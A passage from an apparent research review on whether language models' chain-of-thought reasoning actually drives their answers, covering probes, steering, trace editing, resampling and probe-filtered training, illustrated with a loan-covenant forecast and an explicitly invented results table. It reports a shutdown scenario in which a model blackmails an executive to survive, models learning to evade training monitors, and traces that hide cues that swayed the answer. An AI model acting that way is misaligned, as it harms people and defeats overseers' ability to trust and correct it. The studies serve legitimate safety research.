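For the covenant forecast, a researcher could run both tests on the same model, separately and together. The model would answer with the full file and with the earnings report deleted, in each case both with and without its three scenarios. The researcher should ask for the chance of a breach every time, so that the number always refers to the same event. These invented results show what four different models might do.

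| How the model reaches its forecast | Full file, scenarios | Report deleted, scenarios | Full file, no scenarios | Report deleted, no scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs the scenarios to make use of the accounts | 43% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| It uses the accounts at once and adds scenarios afterwards | 43% | 12% | 43% | 12% |
| It uses the accounts at first, but a stock base case overrides them | 12% | 12% | 43% | 12% |
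| It ignores the accounts throughout | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Skipping the scenarios does not change the answer of a model that uses the accounts at once, or of one that ignores them and gives a general rate for borrowers. A researcher who ran only that test could not tell the two apart. Deleting the report distinguishes them, because only the model that uses the accounts changes its answer. But deletion alone cannot distinguish a model that ignores the accounts from one whose stock base case overrides them, since both answer 12% with and without the report. The scenarios make the forecast worse only in the model with the stock base case, so that model forecasts better when it skips them.

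Sarfati and colleagues removed articles from the 8B model's prompts but skipped the reasoning of the 32B model, so their results cannot be placed in this table. The 32B model always had the full prompt when it was forced to answer early, so we don't know how many of its early answers would have changed if an important article had been missing.

Deleting one document may not be enough either, because the fall in earnings could also appear in the cash-flow statement, the directors' commentary and the debt ratio itself. Yuan and colleagues examined only 26 questions about financial reports, but 54% of them had a copy of a needed fact outside the annotated location. If the forecast stays at 43% after the earnings report is deleted, the researcher should remove the other copies before concluding that the report did not matter.

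Once every copy of the evidence is gone, a general rate for borrowers and a stock base case both become sensible answers. Making the earnings rise instead of fall, as in the paired files described earlier, avoids this problem, but the edit has to be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, a 7-billion-parameter model still gave its memorized answer in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. A larger model's responses often pointed out the substitution and disputed it.

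As with cross-scoring, the researcher should compare the base cases instead of whole traces. Three runs per prompt would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 43% and 12%. Even if single forecasts had a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two averages of three would have a standard deviation of only about 6.5 points. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take many more runs.

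Neither test changes the content of the scenarios. A model can reach an answer without reasoning and still follow whatever reasoning is in its context, so the model that reaches 43% before writing any scenarios might still answer 12% if someone replaced its base case with the stock one.

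## Models that settle on an answer early and keep reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues forced an answer only before the reasoning had started. If researchers force an answer at many points along a trace, they can see roughly when the model settles on its answer and how much it writes afterwards. In a three-case trace, this could show whether the model settled on its answer before it considered the adverse case.

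In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers this way in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps.

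### Three readings of one trace

At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe predicted it from the model's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it was leading to, or "N/A" if the text did not yet favour one.

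Gemini had instructions not to solve the question itself, so its prediction measures how much the text has revealed. The probe learned which parts of the trace to weight, and on MMLU it predicted R1's final answer correctly 88% of the time. A simpler probe that used one position at a time was correct 32% of the time, little better than guessing among four options.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, but Gemini could not identify the answer until later. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, all three had low accuracy at first and improved together.

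To measure this, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the trace, smoothed the curves, and compared their slopes in each 5% of the trace. Performativity is the average difference between the slope for the probe (or forced answering) and the slope for Gemini. For example, if the probe's accuracy rose in a straight line from 80% to 100% over the whole trace and Gemini's from 30% to 95%, the slopes would be 0.20 and 0.65, and performativity would be 0.45. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer at about the rate the model reaches it.

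| Model and questions | Probe against Gemini | Forced answer against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was far more performative on the easier questions than on the harder ones. GPT-OSS's performativity figure was roughly half as high on the harder questions, so much of its reasoning on them still looks performative.

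The performativity measure compares slopes, not levels, so it misses a constant gap. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of Gemini from start to finish, performativity would be zero even though the text lagged behind the model throughout. That doesn't seem to explain R1's low performativity on GPQA-Diamond, where all three methods began near chance.

The two sets of questions also differ in ways other than difficulty. A better comparison uses distilled models (smaller models trained on R1's outputs), which answered the same MMLU questions. The probe could generally identify the answer earlier in larger models, for which the questions were presumably easier. But the results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were nearly the same.

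### Hesitation and second thoughts

Traces often contain remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If a model wrote these while its internal answer never changed, they would be performative. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. For R1 on MMLU, there were 215 such traces out of 522.

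For R1, these steady traces had 0.020 such moments per step, and the rest had 0.045. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The abstract's claim that the moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong for a twofold difference. The overall rates imply that about 85% of R1's moments and 90% of GPT-OSS's fell outside the steady traces, but so did roughly 72% and 84% of all steps. Some of the other traces may also have had no large shift, since they would include any trace that stayed at 80% throughout.

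If hesitation reflected real changes of mind, the two should also occur close together. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's output as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied with the size of the window and the shift.

Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% for the same answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, but it changed when R1 wrote that the versions differ. The alternatives in the first trace apparently had no effect on R1's confidence, even though the trace reads as if R1 were weighing them, much like a three-case forecast.

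Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most. In GPT-OSS 20B's traces on mathematics problems, this sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. Afterwards the model often hedged and rechecked its work, but its answer didn't change.

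The position of this sentence depended more on the model family than on the task. Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, whereas GPT-OSS 20B took 43% to 68%. Task difficulty therefore only partly explains performative reasoning. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces where the model was right without any reasoning, so even when the model needed to reason, it tended to continue after settling on an answer.

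The later text still affected some answers. When the researchers altered half of the numbers after the decisive sentence, 28% of the answers changed, compared with 73% when they altered half of the numbers before it.

One could test a forecaster's trace in the same way. In the covenant example, the base case contributes 3.5 points to the 11.5% answer and the adverse case the other 8. If the model answers about 11.5% when stopped after the base case, it did not need to work through the adverse case to reach that answer. If it answers 5% at that point and 11.5% at the end, working through the adverse case probably changed the answer.

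### Decoding the answer in advance and changing it

Neither the probe nor forced answering shows that the early answer causes the final one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether it does by changing the models' activations (the steering method mentioned in the previous section). They used five small instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logical deductions, sports and acceptable behaviour.

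The researchers recorded the model's activations just before the reasoning began. They averaged these over the questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction. If the activations consisted of only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no" would give the direction (2, 0).

Given one question the model would answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", this direction correctly identified the "yes" question at least 98% of the time for anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, 81% to 96% for sports, and 69% to 88% for logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction. This fits R1's results, since the answer is hardest to read in advance when the model has to work it out in writing.

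The researchers then took questions the model had answered correctly and tried to push it towards the opposite answer by repeatedly adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it wrote its reasoning. This flipped more than half of the answers. Pushes of equal size in random directions flipped fewer, but still many, because a strong enough disturbance leaves a model guessing, and a guess is wrong half the time. Random pushes had much less effect on the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so their results are the clearest evidence that the direction itself mattered.

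GPT-5-mini then judged what the models had written to support their new, wrong answers. The table covers a random sample of 200 of these traces.

| What the trace contained | Share |
|---|---|
| A false premise, with a conclusion that followed from it | 23.5% |
| True premises, with a conclusion that did not follow | 20% |
| A false premise and a conclusion that did not follow | 54% |
| No fault that the judge could find | 2.5% |

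In one question about a golf tournament, Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada. The steered model wrote, "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada could have come first. In another question, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

Cox and colleagues argue that the golf type of error shows that the model's reasoning is intact, because the model has to pick a falsehood that supports its conclusion. That is a fair point, but more than half of the sampled traces had neither true premises nor a valid conclusion, and such traces became more common as the push got stronger, so some of the flips probably came from general damage. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer. They may therefore have changed some answers directly rather than by altering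 an earlier decision, and the limes trace would look the same in either case.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in three model families. Steering led the models to make up reasoning for the chosen option. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on step-by-step mathematics.

The reasoning that follows an early answer can also change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers changed on the anachronisms task and 10% to 38% on the acceptable behaviour task. This makes it more plausible that a stock base case could override an early forecast.

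It is unclear how far these results apply to models trained to reason at length. On GPT-OSS 20B, steering along the direction worked barely better than steering in a random direction, even for anachronisms, where the answer was easy to decode in advance. Similarly, Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction for a bias such as base-rate neglect could control an instruction-tuned model but did not work cleanly on a related model distilled from a reasoning model. Reasoning models may decide more while writing, or this type of steering may be too crude for them.

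### Commonsense and analytical questions

A covenant forecast is more like a question that calls for everyday knowledge and judgement than a mathematics problem. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied such questions, along with questions from the LSAT (the law-school admission test) and graduate-level science. They compared three instruction-tuned models, two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

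The distilled models changed their answers after reasoning in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The table shows accuracy before and after reasoning for one 32-billion-parameter model of each type, which helps explain the difference.

| Questions | Instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5) | Reasoning (QwQ) | Distilled (R1-Distill-Qwen) |
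|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 87% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| Commonsense (StrategyQA) | 69% → 78% | 73% → 81% | 47% → 78% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36% → 47% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

CSQA has five options, so the distilled model's 19% is no better than guessing. The model evidently had to write something before it could answer, but that does not mean it was weighing the options as it wrote. It is also unusual for such a model to be cut off before it has reasoned. Both studies used the 7-billion-parameter version, and Boppana and colleagues found that a probe predicted its answer much more accurately than forced answering did. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect the difficulty of answering on demand.

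The reasoning model is harder to classify because its reasoning barely affected its accuracy on CSQA but more than doubled it on the LSAT's analytical problems. A model can have a low average rate of changed answers and still depend heavily on its reasoning in a few tasks.

A model could move away from its first answer and then return to it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. To check for this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. The probability stayed mostly flat in the instruction-tuned models, except on harder questions such as those in GPQA. In the distilled models it rose, often sharply at the last step. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B was mostly flat, while QwQ-32B showed larger movements even when its answer stayed the same.

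The researchers then tested whether the traces reported what had influenced the answer. They added a misleading cue to the question, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer field in the question's metadata that looked hidden. When the model switched to the suggested option, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the cue as a reason.

In some distilled models, confidence in the suggested option grew during reasoning, so the trace helped to produce the answer even though it left out the cue that influenced it. In the reasoning models, confidence in the suggested option was usually high from the start and stayed high, even when the trace openly identified the cue as the reason for the answer. Those traces apparently did little to produce the answer.

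A base case can therefore affect the model's answer without faithfully reporting why the model reached it. Suppose the covenant prompt mentions that a senior banker considers the firm safe. The model might adopt a base case of steady trading because of that opinion, become more confident with each sentence, and never mention the banker. Editing the base case would change the forecast but would not reveal the banker's influence.

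### Training models to stop after they have settled

*Drop the Act* proposes a remedy called ProFIL, or probe-filtered reinforcement learning. The researchers first make the model answer after each step of a trace. The commitment point is the earliest step at which its answer is correct, and every later step counts as performative. If the model commits at step c of a T-step trace, the performative share is (T − c)/(T − 1). For example, committing at step 4 of 10 gives a share of 6/9, or 67%.

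They use these labels to train a probe on the activations of the original model, then freeze the probe and that model. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes eight attempts at each problem. The original model processes the text of each attempt, and the probe scores each step. If an attempt's average score reaches a threshold, it gets no reward, even if its answer is correct.

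Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct, but two of them run too long. Without the filter, each correct attempt scores one standard deviation above the group's average, and training makes all four more likely. With the filter, only the two concise attempts earn a reward, so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and those two score 1.73 standard deviations above it. ProFIL thus favours the concise attempts without directly penalising the long ones, which have no influence on the update.

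The researchers trained distilled models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task and compared them with models trained without the filter. A trace counts as "performative" here if the probe scored it at 0.9 or above. For tool use, the figure is instead the average share of planning blocks that scored 0.9 or above.

| Task | Test items | Performative | Accuracy | Length of reasoning |
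|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 500 | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | −19% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 131 | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | −4% |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | −18% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 500 | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | +5% |

The paper summarises these results as reductions of 11% to 100%. The 100% reduction was from three traces to none, and the 50% reduction on MMLU-Redux was from eight to four. Programming is the only task with a large, clear reduction, and its size depends on the cutoff. The share of programming traces scoring at least 0.05 fell only from 48.9% to 40.5%.

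Programming accuracy is also less encouraging than the headline rise from 30% to 37%, which compares the best scores reached during training. The final models scored 21.4% and 18.3%, a difference of four problems, which could easily be chance.

A model trained with a length penalty wrote the shortest programming traces, but 37.4% of them were performative, a higher share than with no penalty, so shorter reasoning alone did not produce the improvement. Many of the traces the probe flagged restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". These headings appeared in 31 of 43 highly performative traces from the unfiltered model and in none of the 131 from the ProFIL model.

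ProFIL would need changes before it could help with forecasts, because a breach probability has no known correct value to mark the commitment point. A researcher could use the model's final number instead, as Scalena and colleagues used a model's final answer. But if the model settled on 11.5% right after writing a stock base case, the filter would discourage it from writing the adverse case and leave the base case in place.

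### Whether the model learns to evade the probe

When a probe determines which attempts earn a reward, the model might learn to pass the probe without improving its reasoning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors during training.

*Drop the Act* addresses this worry partly through ProFIL's design. The probe reads the fixed model's activations, so the model in training can lower its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had already used this arrangement in *Features as Rewards* to train a model to correct its own false claims.

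But a model could learn wording that the probe misjudges. To check for this, the ProFIL researchers used forced answering to relabel programming traces, then tested whether the original probe could still tell performative traces from the rest. It separated them perfectly before, during and after training. This is reassuring, but the perfect score is slightly odd because the same probe had scored 0.928 out of 1 when first tested on new traces from the original model. The later traces may have been easier to classify.

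The researchers also used judges that had no access to the probe's scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of the unfiltered model's programming traces as faithful, and 73% of the ProFIL model's. Another judge compared pairs of traces and chose the one with more padding relative to its length. It picked the unfiltered model's trace in 71% of the mathematics pairs and 72% of the tool-use pairs, but in only 57% of the programming pairs. The probe had recorded by far the largest improvement in programming, so some of that improvement may be specific to the probe. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so it is unknown whether another run would learn to evade the probe.

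## Changing a single reasoning step to see whether the answer follows

To test whether a model's answer depends on one particular step in its trace, such as the sentence that gives the base case, researchers change that step and see whether the answer changes too. Stopping the trace early doesn't test this, because it shows only what the model would answer without the remaining steps.

### Cutting the trace and adding a mistake

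In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran two tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, usually after about four sentences of reasoning. In the truncation test, they cut the trace after each sentence, asked for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer from the full trace. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the assistant continued from there.

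One question said that 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four televisions, then asked what share of all people own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67%.

On algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning.

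The way a developer elicits the reasoning also affects how much the answer depends on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting a trace changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into smaller questions. The answer might therefore depend more or less on a three-case layout than it would on free reasoning about the same file.

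When an inserted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the altered sentence, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

### The continuation test

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these two possibilities. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, then did the following:

1. Alter one step that is a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace.
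2. Delete everything after it.
3. Let the model continue from the altered step to an answer.
4. Classify the continuation.

In a bypass, the model continues as if the altered step were not there and reaches the right answer. In a self-correction, it points out the problem and then reaches the right answer. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

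| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the altered step more often on questions that were harder for it. But the type of edit also differed, because the researchers changed a number or an operator on GSM8K and inserted misleading text on the other sets, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To separate the effects of difficulty and edit type, they tried both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. This table gives the rates of error propagation.

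| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation was about 16 times as high on the harder problems when the edits were numerical, but only about three times as high with misleading text.

Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations, in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. That split seems too lopsided, since the type of edit made a difference of 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic. The regression codes those problems as the hardest level, and most of the edits on them were numerical, so the share for difficulty may include part of the effect of numerical edits.

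A comparison within MMLU is more convincing because the question format and the edits stayed the same. Across 29 subjects, propagation ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, also followed the altered steps more often on all three. Still, some of the correct answers on hard questions were probably lucky guesses, which are easier to change.

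If the pattern extends to forecasts, a base case is more likely to decide the answer when the model finds the forecast hard. Its position matters too. Errors propagated 33.5% of the time when the altered step was a quarter of the way through the trace and 22.5% when it was three quarters of the way through. The base case usually comes before the other two cases, so it can influence more of the trace.

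### Labels that depend on the judge

Another language model, Claude Haiku, classified many of the continuations, and its labels depended heavily on its prompt. When Jia and Mu used four different prompts to have it reclassify the continuations in which the error did not propagate, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. A claim that a model usually corrects itself, or usually ignores its reasoning, could therefore come from the wording of Haiku's prompt.

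The propagation rate stayed the same between prompts only because the researchers did not reclassify those cases. Two people provided a better check by labelling 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. They always agreed on whether an error had propagated, and their final labels matched the study's on that question 96.2% of the time.

The human labels and the study's labels agreed less well on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, propagation was 24% under the human labels and 44% under the study's, because the scoring software had wrongly marked some answers as incorrect. The 40.9% in the table is therefore probably too high, but the benchmarks rank in the same order under the human labels, with MMLU at 15% and GSM8K at 0%.

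### Models trained to reason

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did not fit the pattern. Its propagation rates were 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of self-checking from reasoning training. But they edited the steps the model wrote after its thinking block, so if the original thinking was still in the prompt, the model could have taken the right answer from there.

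von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, avoided this problem by editing the thinking itself. They applied seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine reasoning models, including false facts, faulty steps, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. After each edit, the model continued eight times. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Recovery was worse for the smallest model and when the edit came early.

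This supports the exception, but the test used only problems that all the models had originally solved. It therefore provides little evidence about questions near the limit of a model's ability, where Gemma followed altered steps most often.

### Scoring each step

The continuation test gives each edit one of three labels. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead give each step a numerical True Thinking Score. They change the figures in the step by 1 to 3, stop the model right after it, and measure the model's confidence in the answer it originally gave after its full trace. They repeat this with the figures in the earlier steps changed too, for four confidence levels in total.

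| | Step intact | Step altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | a | b |
| Earlier steps altered | c | d |

The score is the average size of two differences:

score = ½ × (|a − b| + |c − d|)

The difference between a and b measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier reasoning is sound. The difference between c and d measures whether the step can lead the model to its answer when that reasoning is faulty. Suppose a is 0.90, b is 0.88, c is 0.60 and d is 0.20. Altering the step makes little difference when the earlier steps are intact, because they already support the answer, but it makes a large difference when they are faulty. The step's score is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21.

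Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps were decorative in traces from Kimi-K2.6, an open model with roughly 1 trillion parameters, compared with nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super's traces did not reduce accuracy much.

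The score can miss a delayed effect because the model has to answer immediately after the step. A sentence that sets up a calculation may not raise the model's confidence until the model carries out the calculation. Later steps scored higher on average, as expected if the score misses delayed effects, so the estimated share of decorative steps may be somewhat too high.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. For everyday questions without numbers, GPT-5 rewrote each step to include a subtle error, such as changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in a sentence about who sells magazines. As in mathematics, most steps had low scores and a few had high ones.

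### Resampling a sentence instead of editing it

A researcher can also let the model replace the sentence itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, rewound a trace to just before a sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times. They kept the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning and compared their answers with the answers from runs that kept the original sentence. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

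importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

For example, if the model chooses one of two options 80% of the time with the original sentence and 40% of the time with a different sentence in its place, the original sentence's importance is about 0.55 bits. The importance is zero if the replacement doesn't change how often the model chooses each option.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were the most important when the model could finish its reasoning. In forced answering on the same traces, where the model had to answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. A decision to try another method may not change the model's immediate answer, but it determines which calculations come next. The study covered only 20 traces, from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems, so the ranking of sentence types is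 tentative.

Resampling can still underestimate a sentence's effect if the model makes the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the point no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes.

One experiment used a scenario in which a model learns it is about to be shut down and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that made a plan had more effect. A reader would probably have taken the survival statements as the motive.

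### Why inserted text can mislead

Macar and colleagues used the same scenario to compare handwritten text with text that the model produced itself. They inserted sentences such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had effects close to zero on the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model had generated at that exact point had much larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored text that did not fit its earlier reasoning, or quickly moved on from it. So if a forecast stays the same after a researcher inserts a new base case, the forecast could still depend on the original one.

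Reasoning models can also express more doubt after someone inserts text they did not write into their traces. von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt. The rate jumped after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Even a correct step from another model could make a model interrupt its reasoning to check that step.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded a trace without changing its content, only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other kind of edit. The rewording had removed the hedges, and the models continued in the same confident style. A forecast could likewise change because a new base case sounds more certain rather than because it predicts something different. Rewording the original base case without changing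 its meaning would help control for this.

Truncation avoids these problems because it adds nothing to the trace. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls when a step and everything after it are removed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. But truncating at the base case also removes every later step, so the score cannot isolate the base case's effect.

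### Three tests of the covenant base case

To run the continuation test on the covenant example, a researcher could change the base case to "In the base case earnings keep falling, with a 50% chance of a breach", delete everything after it, and let the model finish. If the model keeps its other figures, the forecast rises from 11.5% to 43%.

If the model's answer were already fixed at 11.5%, the rest of its reasoning would have to compensate for the changed step. If it left the adverse case unchanged, it would need to cut the base case's weight from 70% to 7% and give the favourable case 83%. Those weights would be strong evidence of post-hoc reasoning.

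The True Thinking Score needs more changes. Raising 5% to 8% would move the forecast only from 11.5% to 13.6%, but the model's confidence in the exact answer "11.5%" could fall sharply, making a small effect look large. It is better to make a larger edit and measure how far the forecast moves. The researcher should also let the model finish its three cases, because a model that has to answer right after reading "5%" may just repeat that number.

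To resample, the researcher would cut the trace just before the base case and let the model continue from there 100 times. Bogdan and colleagues used a similarity score to decide which new sentences differed in meaning from the original. That score might miss a reversed prediction, so it would be safer to sort the base cases by their stated chance of a breach.

Suppose the model writes a base case of steady trading in 80 runs, where the average forecast is 12%, and a base case of falling earnings in 20 runs, where the average is 41%. All the runs share the same text up to the base case, so only chance determined which one the model wrote. The 29-point gap is therefore a fair estimate of how much the choice of base case changes the forecast.

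| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The forecast rises to about 43% | The base case is load-bearing |
| Continuation | The forecast stays near 11.5% without comment | The base case is decorative, or the model ignored the edit because it looked out of place |
| Continuation | The model rejects the edit and returns to steady trading | The model resists this edit, so the result does not settle whether the original was load-bearing |
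| True Thinking Score | The base case matters whether or not the earlier steps are intact | The base case is load-bearing |
| True Thinking Score | It matters only when the earlier steps are altered | The earlier steps already lead to the same forecast |
| True Thinking Score | It matters only when the earlier steps are intact | The base case works only in combination with them |
| True Thinking Score | It matters in neither condition | The base case is probably decorative |
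| Resampling | Different base cases lead to different forecasts | The base case is load-bearing |
| Resampling | Different base cases lead to the same forecast | The base case is decorative, unless steady trading reappears later in the trace |
| Resampling | The model writes the same base case every time | There is nothing to compare, so the researcher has to edit the sentence |

If the model rejects an edit and cites the accounts, it has at least processed their contents. If it instead returns to steady trading with another stock phrase, the base case may be boilerplate that is hard to remove.

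None of these results shows whether the base case came from the accounts, since the answer can also depend on a boilerplate base case. Jia and Mu likewise limit their claims to how the reasoning affects the answer.

Forecasts also lack the known answers that most of these studies relied on. The continuation test uses the label "error propagation" only when the answer is wrong, but nobody knows yet whether the firm will breach its covenant. Changing 5% to 50% might even improve the forecast, so the researcher can record only whether the forecast followed the edit. The other two methods are easier to adapt because they compare the model's answers with one another.

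The closest example of such a judgement is a test in which Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. Sentences that described an applicant's past work as more senior than the vacancy made the model more likely to answer "no". When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. The same could be true of a forecast's closing remark that the risk is low.

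### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

If a base case turns out to be decorative, a developer might want to train the model to use it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three properties that such training could aim for. With C for the input, R for the trace and A for the answer, as before, they are:

- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so the uncertainty that remains once the trace is known, H(A|R), is low.
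- Completeness: once the trace is known, the input reveals almost nothing more about the answer, so I(C;A|R) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The researchers estimate sufficiency by measuring how uncertain another model is about the answer when it is given only the trace. They estimate completeness and necessity by measuring how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the model's representation of each word. They rate completeness higher when the answer is less sensitive to the input, and necessity higher when it is more sensitive to the trace.

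They checked these measures on two models that had changed their answers after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%, and all three measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. This is a weak check because it ranks only two models. An alternative measure of necessity, which blocks the answer's access to the trace, incorrectly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful.

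The researchers then tried four changes to reinforcement learning, none of which alters the reward. The most consistent, CoT Gradient, has the model learn only from its processing of the trace, not of the prompt or the answer. Two others prevent training from strengthening the answer's direct use of the prompt, and the last disturbs the model's representation of the prompt during training.

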